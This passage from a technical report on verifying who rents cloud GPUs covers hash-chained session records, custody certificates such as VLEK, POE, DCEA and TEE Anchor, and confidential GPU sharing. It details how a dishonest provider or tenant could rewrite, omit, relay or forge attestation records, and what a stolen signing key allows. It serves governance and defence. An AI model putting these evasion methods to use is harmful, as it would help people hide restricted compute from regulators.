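Some fields in the record are better supported than others. The chips sign the measurements, and the nonce in their reports can be traced to Z. The start and end times are supported only by the signer's word. A record for 14:00 to 14:01 relies on reports from about those two times, and the verifier has to assume that nothing changed in between.

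### Changed, removed and missing entries

A hash chain makes it hard to edit the records later. Each GPU has its own chain, computed as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value and recordᵢ contains every field except the previous hash. Entry i stores hᵢ₋₁, and the signature covers hᵢ.

Suppose a chain has four records and P changes the account in record 2 from D to C. The verifier recomputes h₂, and the result doesn't match the value stored in record 3. If P deletes record 2 instead, record 3 follows record 1 but still stores h₂ where the verifier expects h₁. The sequence numbers also jump from 1 to 3.

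If P holds the signing key, it can repair the chain by recomputing and re-signing every later record. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log, states that its chain cannot expose such a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the verifier. An outsider who kept an old hash would notice the change.

Dropping the last record is easier because no later record refers to it. Without record 4, records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* therefore lets the verifier check the chain against a copy of the latest hash and the number of records, both stored elsewhere.

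Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, deliberately produced this failure in a system that decides whether AI agents may take certain actions and logs each decision in a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm entries before writing them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run, yet all the chains still verified. Shaw found the losses by comparing the log with the clients' own lists of answers. C could protect itself in the same way by keeping a signed copy of each session record.

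That would not expose a session that P never logged. If P lets D use a server for a night without making any entry, there is no chain to check, and D has no reason to complain. A verifier can discover the omission only if it knows that the server exists and expects a record for every minute, including idle ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related method called compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others check it, and then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The argument works only for chips in the registry, so the paper also discusses physical inspections and tracking chips from the factory.

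P's systems could also refuse to hand over any GPUs until the log has stored the start of the session. Shaw's system normally gives no answer before it has saved the record. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, no decision that a client received was missing from the log, but the log also held 287 decisions that the client never received. Likewise, a start record could describe a session that never began. P can also always bypass this check, because it runs the software itself.

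### Who signs the records

| Signer | What could be false | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | The account, the times, and which machine a report came from | Any session |
| Software inside the machine | The account, if someone gives the software the wrong one | Any period when the provider stops the machine or cuts its network |
| Tenant alone | The real user and the times | Any session the tenant wants to hide |
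| Provider and tenant together | Whatever they agree to falsify | Whatever they agree to leave out |
| The device's security processor | The account, which it must get from someone else | Periods when the device has no power |

P is the obvious party to sign these records because it assigns the servers. It cannot forge a chip's report, but it can pass along a report from another machine and attach any account number to it.

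Software inside the confidential virtual machine is more independent. If the verifier knows the software's measurement, neither P nor C can replace it unnoticed. P can still shut down the virtual machine or drop its network traffic, and according to Spina and colleagues, confidential computing does not protect against either. The GPU may also be a weak point. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers a server whose protected software issues nonces and logs the responses, and concludes that this software cannot ensure that an untrusted GPU behaves correctly.

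C may be covering for someone, so its signature is more useful as a check on P. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a tenant without special access can measure small delays inside a GPU and use the pattern as a fingerprint. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the correlation between patterns never fell below 0.9997. C could use the fingerprint to detect whether P moved its work to a different GPU.

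If P and C must both sign each record, P cannot invent a session for C, and C cannot later deny a session it signed for. Either can delay a record by refusing to sign it. The arrangement fails if they collude.

A security processor in or beside the GPU would be the hardest signer to corrupt. Today's processors sign a report on request and do not keep a history of sessions. A new one could number its entries, so P could not omit any without leaving a gap. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. In November 2024, they thought one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in 2026, cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms still had no working prototypes. It also warns that an added processor would be a single point of failure.

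### An outside log and a trusted clock

P can rewrite its chain without being caught only if nobody else has the old hashes. Requiring P to send each new hash to an append-only log run by another organisation would prevent this. That organisation needs only the hashes, so P does not have to tell it anything about C.

Linked hashes are an old idea, which *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. It names Certificate Transparency as the system that brought append-only logs to the whole internet. Certificate Transparency logs website certificates and arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. A log built this way has to supply only about 14 hashes to prove that one record is among the day's 11,520. A log's operator may promise to add an entry later and then fail to add it, so C should check that its records appear.

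The less often P sends its hashes, the longer it has to cheat. *CUSTOS* (2026) describes a test on a log of 10,000 entries that fixed its state after every 1,000 entries. Each of the 1,000 trials altered a field, deleted an entry or replaced the name of the responsible party. The paper claims detection only for changes made after the log had fixed its state, and only while the signing key is safe. C's server would take about two hours to produce 1,000 records, and until then P could replace D's pseudonym with C's.

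A timestamp service, whose clock P does not control, signs a hash of the record together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then. The nonce already gives the earliest time of signing, and the timestamp gives the latest, so the verifier doesn't have to note when each report arrived. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that public logs and timestamp services rely on a designated authority or group of operators, so the verifier has to trust them too.

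Outside timestamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief who copies the signing key in September can create records dated April. The draft standard *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) warns that its format provides no way to tell these from genuine records, and suggests an append-only log or outside witnesses as possible remedies. If the log received the genuine records' hashes in April, its April entries will not include the hashes of the forged ones.

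### Intervals, restarts and a dishonest publisher

The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues covers much of what continuous records need. Its 60-second default applies to evidence about the running software, such as whether anyone has modified the operating system's kernel. The draft calls for checks of the hardware and system image mainly at start-up and when someone deploys new software, so a fresh report from every GPU each minute goes beyond the default. The draft leaves operators to work out whether their systems can handle frequent reports from many GPUs.

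In the framework, an appraiser inside or next to the protected machine compares the evidence with expected values, and a publisher sends the results to the relying party. Every result has a timestamp, a signature and a counter that rises by one each time. The relying party rejects any result whose counter is not higher than the last one, so nobody can replay an old result. Under that rule alone, it would still accept a jump from 840 to 846, so a regulator who wants a complete record should also check for gaps.

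A machine also fails if it sends nothing for too long. The recommended limit is twice the reporting interval, or two minutes at the default setting. The relying party can ask for an extra check at any time.

A restart begins a new attestation session and resets the counter. The relying party must stop trusting the old session and check everything again. But C's lease continues through a restart, so the session records must link the two chains. Lucid's *AI Passports*, the documentation for certificates that the company issues about AI applications, describes a similar feature called a chain splice. When a program restarts with a new signing key, the certificate lists the change and ties the new key to new attestation evidence.

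The first record after C's server restarts could include the last hash from before the restart. That hash is not secret, so D could include it too if P had given D the server in the meantime. A should therefore check C's account key again before certifying the new tenant key.

The draft also considers a publisher that hides failures or sends old results. It offers three defenses:

- The publisher cannot forge the signed evidence, because it does not have the protected machine's keys.
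- If the publisher stops sending results, the relying party treats the machine as untrusted.
- Results also go to a public append-only log, so anyone can compare the log with what the publisher sent.

The comparison exposes a publisher that sends different results to the relying party and the log. If the publisher withholds the same result from both, their records still match, and only the counter or the absence of a message can reveal the omission.

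### Five missing minutes

Suppose the records for C's server are complete for one day except from 14:00 to 14:05. Each of the eight GPUs is missing five records, so the verifier has 11,480 of the expected 11,520.

The sequence numbers help explain a gap in the records. If they jump from 840 to 846, the software counted five records that are now missing. Record 846 stores h₈₄₅, so if someone finds the missing records later, the verifier can check that they are the originals. If the numbers continue from 840 to 841 but the time jumps by five minutes, the software made no records in that period.

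Neither pattern shows that D used the server, because the network may have failed, A may have been unable to issue nonces, or P may have paused the virtual machine for maintenance. If the REPORT_ID in the processor's report is the same before and after the gap, C's virtual machine still existed and did not restart. P could still have taken the GPUs away for a few minutes, but C's own logs might show an interrupted job.

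During a network failure, C's software could keep making records with the last nonce it received and send them at 14:05. The verifier could confirm that the chips signed these reports between the time A issued the nonce and 14:05, but not that they signed one each minute, because the software could have collected them all in the final seconds.

Under a literal reading of the MITRE draft, the machine would fail after two minutes of silence. The draft recommends completely redeploying a failed machine, so a faulty network cable could stop a long training run. For a KYC check, it would make more sense to record the gap and ask P and C to explain it. A single five-minute gap is 0.35% of the day, but one every hour adds up to two hours a day and deserves a closer look.

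Even a complete set of 11,520 records does not rule out that C has let D log in.

### Records that clouds and chip makers already issue

No cloud provider appears to issue records that combine a verified account, a tenant's key and reports from the chips over a whole rental. Several existing records contain some of these parts.

A bill shows who paid and for how long. An audit log shows what an account asked the provider to do, such as start a server. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log, comes with a chain of signed digest files containing hashes of the logs. If a digest is missing, AWS's checking tool reports the period it cannot validate. This protects well against a customer's employee who deletes log files, but *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that it relies on trusting AWS, which is a problem if AWS is a party to the dispute. The signatures also cover Amazon's account of events, not a report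 from the machine.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has the opposite gap. A program on each server collects data about the machine, which NVIDIA (2026) lists as power, temperature, memory, network use and errors. The list does not include the customer's account. The service also attests GPUs, either daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA supports attestation for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Operators choose whether to install the program and can disconnect it with one command, after which it sends no more data. P could therefore stop the reports whenever it liked, although a regulator that expected daily results would notice they were missing.

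Other services sign a receipt for each answer from an AI model. Phala's *Receipt* ties hashes of the request and the response to an attested gateway, the program that passes messages to the model. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft standard for such receipts, does not cover session management or receipts that combine separate attestation documents from a processor and a GPU. These receipts help a user prove what a service answered, but they do not record who rented the server between answers.

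Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, stores its leases on a public blockchain, so the provider cannot secretly change them. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a lease as an agreement that fixes a price and reserves resources, and does not mention hardware reports. According to Akash's *Providers & Leases*, when a customer runs out of money, the provider stops the programs but the lease remains.

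The closest design is still being built. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces a test on two eight-GPU H100 servers at a government-funded research institute. A separate security board starts before each server, checks the server's firmware and signs data about its power use. Another device compares the evidence with a signed description of the job and issues a chained receipt. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid wants to finish within 18 months.

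The first version is meant to verify where the servers are, how their operator uses them and which model is loaded, but not who the customer is. A KYC version would therefore have to add an account and a tenant-held key to the receipts. Lucid also acknowledges that the system cannot detect undeclared computers.

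## Certificates that show who owns or runs a machine

A session record identifies the processor and GPUs that a customer used, but a verifier that receives an unfamiliar CHIP_ID cannot tell whether the chip is in P's data center, a competitor's data center or a stranger's garage. Who has custody of a chip matters more since researchers disclosed physical attacks in 2025. *Proof of Cloud* puts the cost of the equipment for these attacks at less than $1,000. Four recent schemes connect a machine to the organisation that controls it.

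### AMD's signing key for each provider

AMD's processors normally sign attestation reports with a key that the firmware derives from a secret in the chip. Since November 2022, AMD's specification has included an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), the kind of provider-specific key that Amazon's AMD machines use. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how a provider gets one:

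1. The provider enrols with AMD, which keeps secret seeds for that provider.
2. The provider sends AMD a server's CHIP_ID and firmware version.
3. AMD derives the key material from the provider's seed and the firmware version, and encrypts it so that only that chip can decrypt it.
4. The provider loads the encrypted file into the chip's firmware, which can then sign reports with the VLEK.

The provider can bar a virtual machine from using the chip's own key. Otherwise, software inside the virtual machine can choose between the two.

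The VLEK certificate contains the provider's name, the processor generation and the firmware version, but no chip identifier, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). AMD takes the name from the certificate the provider uses to connect to AMD's service. A verifier has to trust AMD to protect the seeds, and trust the provider to request keys only for servers it guards.

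Asad and colleagues explain that some cloud providers do not want outsiders to recognise individual chips. The VLEK gives them that privacy because all of P's servers with the same processor generation and firmware share one key. But it also makes P harder to check. If P used one server to answer for 100, chip-specific keys would reveal it. With a VLEK and a masked CHIP_ID, nobody can tell from the reports whether one server answered or 100. The VLEK therefore helps against a relay to a machine outside P's fleet, but not against a relay within it. A customer who only wants to avoid machines outside the fleet loses little, whereas a regulator investigating P loses more, because it can't tell whether each server answered for itself.

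### Intel's ownership endorsements

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement, separate from the attestation report and its MROWNER field, that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, from a company that runs infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, explains the process:

1. The provider keeps an inventory of the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
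2. When a server first starts, it generates a second identifier, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which a factory reset can replace. Intel signs a manifest that links the PIID to the server's processors.
3. The provider compares the manifest with its inventory and signs an endorsement containing the PIID and the owner's name.
4. A virtual machine on the server produces attestation evidence, which includes the PIID.
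5. The verifier checks the evidence and the endorsement, and confirms that both contain the same PIID.

Intel has published a draft format for these endorsements, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). It defines the owner as the operational entity that controls the machine. If a finance company holds title to a server and leases it to P, the endorsement should therefore name P rather than the finance company.

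Intel does not sign the endorsements, and each verifier must decide which signers to trust. The signer and the owner can be different companies. Bronk and colleagues require the verifying software to show the owner's name and recommend that it show the signer's too. A regulator should look at both, since a valid signature from an unknown company provides very little assurance.

The draft's preferred way to identify the owner is by internet domain name, but the draft also allows a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies. The code would suit a KYC check better because it identifies a specific company in a register.

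### Data Center Execution Assurance

A POE shows who controls a server but not what software the operator runs underneath the virtual machine. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the scheme in *Proof of Cloud*, can cover both. It uses a TPM, a security chip in the server that records hashes of the software as the server starts. For a server that a single customer rents whole, it works like this:

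1. At start-up, an Intel feature measures the firmware, the host operating system and the program that runs virtual TPMs, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved configuration. A certificate from the provider connects this key to one of its servers.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public signing key into its own attestation report.
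4. The verifier sends fresh nonces and receives signed evidence from both the processor and the TPM. It checks both certificate chains, the hash of the TPM's key, and whether the two sets of measurements agree where they overlap.

An attacker could run the virtual machine in a garage and forward the TPM's part of the challenge to a genuine cloud server. Flashbots expects the hash to expose this, since the virtual machine in the garage would refer to a different TPM key. The measured start-up adds protection because the cloud server's key stops working if someone changes the host software that the TPM has measured.

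DCEA has a simpler version for ordinary cloud machines, in which the provider manages the host and supplies a virtual TPM. In both versions, the verifier trusts the provider to guard its buildings and to certify only its own TPMs. *Proof of Cloud* argues that this trust is reasonable because a provider that attacked its own servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for Google but much less persuasive for a small data-center company whose biggest customer is the customer a regulator is looking for.

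The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's reports lack the runtime registers that DCEA compares with the TPM's measurements, so the current design would need changes to work on AMD. DCEA also requires providers to give tenants access to a TPM, and Flashbots notes that not all of them do.

### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, needs no TPM and works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation signs a certificate over the processor's unique identifier:

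1. P's administrator takes an attestation report or a manufacturer's certificate from the server, checks it against the chip maker's root key, and extracts the identifier.
2. P puts the identifier in a certificate, signs it with a key that leads back to P's own root key, and publishes the certificate.
3. When the server later attests, the verifier first checks the evidence in the usual way.
4. The verifier then checks P's certificate and compares its identifier with the one in the evidence. It can also check P's list of revoked certificates.

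P could have certified the chip's signing key instead, but that key changes with each security update to the firmware, so P would need to issue new certificates for its whole fleet.

Sakurai repeated each measurement at least 200 times. On an Intel TDX machine, the additional check took about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% of the roughly 14 milliseconds that ordinary verification took. In a second test, which used Intel's older SGX technology, Microsoft's remote service did the ordinary verification. The additional check took about 5.5 milliseconds, only 4.5% of a much longer process. Looking up revoked certificates added less than a millisecond, and registering a machine took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

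For comparison, Sakurai cites the work on DCEA, in which signed evidence takes about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds from a virtual one. TEE Anchor is faster, but it provides no evidence about the host software. The difference in speed also matters little for a KYC check, because a verifier that contacted a server once a minute would spend less than 1% of its time waiting, even with a physical TPM.

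Any organisation can issue these certificates. If P certifies its own chips, the verifier learns only that P claims them, and P could also certify a chip in someone's garage. A regulator who distrusts P would be better served by a certificate from an inspector who has visited the data center.

In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, independent organisations already share this responsibility. They keep a joint registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations. According to Sakurai, registering a machine involves costly steps, such as having members witness it in person, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai sees this cost as a drawback, but the registry gives a regulator evidence beyond P's own word.

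| Scheme | Who vouches for custody | What the verifier can recognise | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for chips the provider selects | The provider | AMD |
| POE | The owner, or a company signing for it | The owner and the machine | Intel |
| DCEA | The provider | The provider, the machine and, on whole servers, the host software | Intel, in the prototype |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The organisation and the processor | Intel, AMD and Arm |

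### The missing GPUs

None of the four schemes covers GPUs, although a regulator cares about the server because of its GPUs. Even with a valid certificate for the processor, the eight GPU reports could have come from another company's building.

TEE Anchor's method would be the easiest to extend to GPUs, because NVIDIA's GPUs already have unique identifiers and certificates. P could issue nine certificates for C's server, one for the processor and one for each of the eight GPUs. If each check took about 5 milliseconds, as it does for processors, all nine would take about 45 milliseconds. The certificates would show that P claims all nine chips, but not that the chips are in the same server. P would also have to update its records whenever a technician replaced a GPU, since the old one might be repaired and sold separately.

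### What a stolen signing key can forge

A thief who extracts the signing key from a processor can write attestation reports on an ordinary computer. Everything that relies on those reports then becomes doubtful:

- **Account-bound nonces.** The thief can sign any nonce, so a correct answer no longer shows that the server received the challenge.
- **Tenant-held keys.** The thief can put the hash of any public key into a report and make a key on a laptop look as if protected software created it.
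- **Launch approval.** The thief can copy the expected measurement and the hash of C's ID key into the report, although C never approved the launch.
- **Session records.** The hash chain can be perfectly intact while every new entry points to a forged report.

The thief cannot produce C's signature. If A requires C's account key before certifying anything, the thief also needs that key or C's cooperation. The GPUs sign with separate keys, so the thief must obtain genuine GPU reports or steal those keys too. C can remove these obstacles by helping the thief, because C can supply the signature and has access to real GPUs.

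Custody certificates help if the stolen key comes from a machine outside P's fleet. The chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier, and P has never certified that identifier, so TEE Anchor's check fails. If the key comes from one of P's own servers, the check passes until P or the chip maker revokes a certificate. Sakurai points out that P can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

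A stolen VLEK is worse because the thief could use it to forge reports for every server in P's fleet with the same processor generation and firmware. The thief could also write any CHIP_ID into those reports, because the certificate contains no chip identifier to check it against.

Updating the firmware normally limits the damage from a leaked key, because a chip's key for one version can't be used to derive its key for the next. However, Asad and colleagues describe an attack on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors that extracted the seed from which the keys for all versions are derived. Requiring newer firmware would not have stopped forgeries from those chips.

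P is also well placed to steal keys, since the servers are in its building, and its custody certificates would still be accurate while it did so. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, and DCEA relies on the provider's reputation. Both choices make sense when the provider is protecting a customer from outsiders, but they don't protect a regulator who suspects the provider itself.

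### When the server is sold

Suppose P sells C's old server to another company, Q, in June 2027. If P's certificate remains valid, verifiers will still conclude that P operates the server. Q could use this to attract customers who trust P's security. If someone misuses the server in August, a regulator will ask P for the customer's name, and P will have no record of it.

With TEE Anchor, P has to revoke the certificate and publish an updated list. The verifier then has to fetch that list to see the revocation, but fetching it is optional. The processor keeps its identifier, so Q can issue its own certificate for the same chip. If P forgets to revoke its certificate, two valid certificates name different operators, and a verifier that has seen only P's has no reason to suspect a problem. Sakurai leaves resettable identifiers for future work.

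The draft describing Intel's endorsements has no mechanism for revoking a single endorsement, though the signer can group endorsements under one intermediate certificate and revoke the whole group. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes owner. The server then generates a new PIID, so the old endorsement no longer matches any machine.

Someone has to carry out the reset, and Q has no incentive to if it wants to pass for P. Without the reset, the old endorsement remains usable until it expires. The draft advises short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years, so an endorsement that P signed on 2 June 2026 would last until 2 June 2031, almost four years after the sale.

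A reset also makes old records harder to follow. An investigator who knows the server's PIID from C's session records would not recognise the new one. An investigator who can obtain both Intel manifests could connect the two PIIDs through the permanent processor identifiers.

AMD's firmware deletes a VLEK when the provider shuts down the SEV-SNP platform. But the loading procedure in AMD's specification does not involve contacting AMD again, so Q could apparently reload the key if it gets the encrypted file along with the server and the firmware version matches. Revoking the key's certificate would also affect P's remaining servers. It is also unclear how AMD would revoke just one VLEK certificate, because AMD gives them all the serial number zero and ordinary revocation lists identify certificates by serial number.

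For DCEA, P would have to revoke its certificate for the physical TPM, which normally leaves with the server.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn in *Mind the Gap* that an operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data center while the machine keeps a valid PIID. If P were dishonest, it could ship such servers to a restricted company's own building without selling them, and they would still attest as P's. The certificates would not show that the servers had moved, though inspectors who visited regularly might notice they were missing.

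### The landlord's name and the tenant's

P keeps custody of a server it rents out, so none of these custody certificates has to change when C's lease ends and D's begins. They identify P and make some relays harder, but they do not identify the customer renting the server. An investigator can use them to find out which company's customer records to request.

The certificates Google signs for its virtual TPMs come closer to identifying a customer. Flashbots reports that they include the virtual machine's identifier and its project, the unit in which Google groups a customer's resources. Google could look up the account behind the project, but an outsider would need Google's help and would have to trust its records.

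P could issue something similar for a whole server by signing a certificate that lists the identifiers of all nine chips, C's pseudonym and the dates of the lease. C could keep a copy in case P later named another tenant. But if P and C had agreed from the start to hide D, the certificate would be false even though every chip identifier in it was correct.

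## Virtualized and shared accelerators

A certificate that lists a server's nine chips under C's pseudonym is accurate only if C has all nine. P may instead rent the eight GPUs to eight customers, divide one GPU into pieces, let several virtual machines take turns on it, or run many people's programs inside a single virtual machine. In each case, the GPU's report identifies only the physical GPU.

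### A whole GPU for one virtual machine

In passthrough, P assigns an entire GPU to one virtual machine, and only the driver inside that machine can use it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes no other kind of assignment for NVIDIA's confidential mode. If C has the virtual machine, C's driver requests the GPU's report and supplies the nonce.

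The report does not show that this driver is trustworthy. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security firm's assessment of confidential GPUs on Google Cloud, warns that a compromised driver could tamper with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU. The verifier therefore also needs evidence from the processor's side that C's virtual machine loaded a trustworthy driver.

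The session begins when the driver and the GPU exchange public values and compute a shared secret, much as the two ends of a TLS connection do. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier study by some of the researchers who reconstructed the H100's attestation process, list 44 keys that the driver and the GPU derive from this secret. When C's lease ends and P gives the GPU to D, the handover should go like this:

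1. P's host software detaches the GPU from C's virtual machine.
2. The GPU resets. One of its security processors deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before anything else on the server can see it.
3. P attaches the GPU to D's virtual machine, where the driver starts a new session with new keys.
4. D's driver requests a report, which contains the same device identifier that C's reports did.

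The wiping is essential because the H100 does not encrypt its memory while it runs. It only blocks access to a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the memory, so without wiping, the next user could read any data C left there.

The driver also sends commands to wipe memory whenever it frees some during a session. It signs these commands so the host can't alter them, but Gu, Stephen and colleagues found that the host could read them and manipulate the unprotected completion signals sent to the driver. They based their account of the reset itself on NVIDIA's patents because the GPU's firmware is closed.

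None of NVIDIA's published claims counts resets or sessions, so D's first report does not show that the GPU's user has changed. For a session record, that information has to come from the processor's report, where a new REPORT_ID shows that a different virtual machine is running, and from the tenant's key.

### One server, several customers

P can also create eight confidential virtual machines on one server and give each a GPU. NVIDIA (2025) announced support for this in its August release notes. But *Supported Platforms*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for confidential containers, requires P to assign all the GPUs on a host to one virtual machine, even in single-GPU passthrough. Taken literally, this would allow single-GPU passthrough only on servers with one GPU.

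Splitting a server weakens one of the defenses against relays. When C rented the whole server, a verifier could compare the processor's CHIP_ID with the one it had recorded at the start of the lease. On a split server, the virtual machines of C and D report the same CHIP_ID. If C forwarded a challenge to D's virtual machine, the CHIP_ID would still match, and so would P's custody certificate for that processor.

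The verifier can still tell the two apart if it records C's REPORT_ID together with the identifier of C's GPU. An answer from D's virtual machine would contain a different pair. If P lent C's GPU to D overnight, C's virtual machine could not get reports from that GPU, and the session records would have a gap or show another GPU.

AMD's processors also give each virtual machine its own memory encryption key. Asad and colleagues note that these keys differ even when two virtual machines start from identical images. Separate keys keep D from reading C's memory, but a verifier cannot use them as identifiers because they stay secret.

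### Tying a device to one virtual machine

Matching nonces show that a processor and a GPU answered the same challenge, but C's software could have collected the GPU's answer over a network. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) makes the processor and the device cooperate to establish which virtual machine the device belongs to. Gu, Stephen and colleagues outline the process:

1. P's host software assigns the GPU to C's confidential virtual machine and starts the GPU's attestation.
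2. A trusted component on the processor's side contacts a trusted component inside the GPU and checks the GPU's identity and measurements against its policy.
3. It passes the evidence to C's virtual machine, which makes the final decision.
4. If C's virtual machine accepts the GPU, the processor lets the GPU read and write that machine's private memory.

A related standard encrypts the traffic between the two chips. Without TDISP, the GPU cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver has to pass encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. NVIDIA presents TDISP mainly as a way to avoid this slow step. For a KYC check, the stronger link between the GPU and the virtual machine matters more than the speed. P could still take the GPU away from C, but D's virtual machine would have to repeat the process before the GPU could use that machine's private memory.

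TDISP ties a GPU to a virtual machine, but C still needs a key or an account-bound nonce to connect that virtual machine to its account. The outside verifier must also learn that C's virtual machine accepted the GPU through TDISP. If the chips' reports do not include this, the verifier must rely on measured software inside the virtual machine to report it accurately.

The processor and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must let the encrypted traffic pass through. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible processors, firmware and drivers, but the release notes from the same month list only modes that use bounce buffers. TDISP assigns device interfaces, so a GPU with several could in principle give one to each virtual machine, but NVIDIA's white paper covers only whole GPUs.

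### A GPU divided in hardware

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own share of the computing units, memory and cache. Seven customers can then use one GPU at the same time without slowing one another down much.

Public sources conflict on whether MIG works in confidential mode. On a product page, NVIDIA advertises up to seven instances on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, with confidential computing isolating each one. But in *MIG + Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that MIG worked until they switched on confidential mode. The reply is that the combination "is not currently supported".

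CENSUS had the same problem in April 2025. The command to enable MIG on a confidential H100 returned "Not Supported", and the firm could not tell whether the cause was Google's service, the hardware configuration or NVIDIA's software. In another forum thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user points out that NVIDIA's first white paper included a diagram of several confidential tenants on one GPU, which the newer one omits. Someone suggests that the hardware might support this arrangement, but nobody in the thread reports having set it up.

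NVIDIA has improved support for giving several GPUs to one virtual machine. According to its August 2025 release notes, a confidential virtual machine could use only one Blackwell GPU, but the limit was temporary. *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, for single-GPU and multi-GPU passthrough. The list does not include Rubin, the next generation, although NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says Rubin supports confidential computing. NVIDIA has announced that the Vera Rubin platform is in full production and designed to protect a whole rack as one trusted environment.

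| Generation | One GPU in a confidential virtual machine | Several GPUs in one | Confidential partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Supported | Supported for all eight GPUs, with unencrypted links between them | Advertised, but missing from the list of supported platforms |
| Blackwell | Supported | Supported on the B200 | Advertised, but missing from the list of supported platforms |
| Rubin | Advertised | Advertised for a whole rack | No documented configuration found |

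For now, P apparently has to choose between dividing a GPU and running it in confidential mode. P makes this choice, not C, because only a privileged command from the host can switch the H100's confidential mode on or off (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*).

Even if NVIDIA supported the combination, the current report format would identify only the whole GPU. Its claims have no field for a partition, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives Blackwell the same claims as Hopper. CENSUS expects each tenant's virtual machine to run its own driver and hold its own keys. Each tenant could then presumably request a report, but all the reports would contain the same device identifier.

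Reassigning a partition would also need a different procedure. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* says that switching MIG on or off on an A100 requires a reset, but administrators can then create and remove partitions without one. A full reset between tenants would interrupt the other six tenants, so the GPU would have to delete the departing tenant's keys and wipe its memory while the rest of the chip kept running.

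### Virtual GPUs that take turns

P can also create several virtual GPUs on one physical GPU. With time-slicing, each virtual machine has a fixed share of the memory and takes turns using the computing units. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types* covers both time-sliced virtual GPUs and ones that correspond to a MIG partition. According to NVIDIA, P can combine the two in version 19.0 and later of the vGPU software, so that several virtual machines take turns on one partition.

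The host's software creates virtual GPUs and connects them to virtual machines. This conflicts with confidential computing, which assumes the host may be hostile. NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, written for an early-access version of its confidential containers, rules out virtual GPUs and allows only passthrough of a single GPU.

A physical GPU's report would be of little use here even if a tenant could obtain one. It would show that the GPU was genuine when it signed, but not which virtual machine was using it at that moment. That information would have to come from P's software, which has the schedule. When a tenant leaves, the same software takes back that tenant's share of the memory while the GPU continues to serve the others, so a new tenant also depends on P to clear that memory.

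### Many users inside one virtual machine

C may have fifty employees who all run programs in containers, which are software packages that share one operating system. Containers in the same virtual machine also share its driver, its REPORT_ID and its session with the GPU. Any container with enough access to the driver can request a GPU report with a nonce of its choice. When one employee's job ends and another's begins, the driver can wipe the memory it frees, but no reset occurs and no new session starts, so the hardware's reports are the same for both employees.

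C's own software has to record who ran what. That may be enough for C, but a regulator would need the software's measurement and a reason to trust its login records. The problem is harder if the users are C's customers instead of its employees.

Red Hat's OpenShift software instead gives each group of containers its own confidential virtual machine and allows one confidential GPU per group (Red Hat, 2026). Like Intel's verification service, Red Hat's Trustee service sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and combines the results for the CPU and GPU in one token. It can then release a secret to the containers.

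In Red Hat's sample token, both chips pass, but "instance-identity" is 0 for each, which means the verifier makes no claim about which machine this is. The token also contains a hash of configuration data that somebody supplied when deploying the containers. That person could have included C's account number in the data, but could equally have entered D's.

### The three bindings on shared hardware

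The next table assumes that a GPU can produce a report under every arrangement. For partitions and virtual GPUs in confidential mode, this goes beyond what NVIDIA documents.

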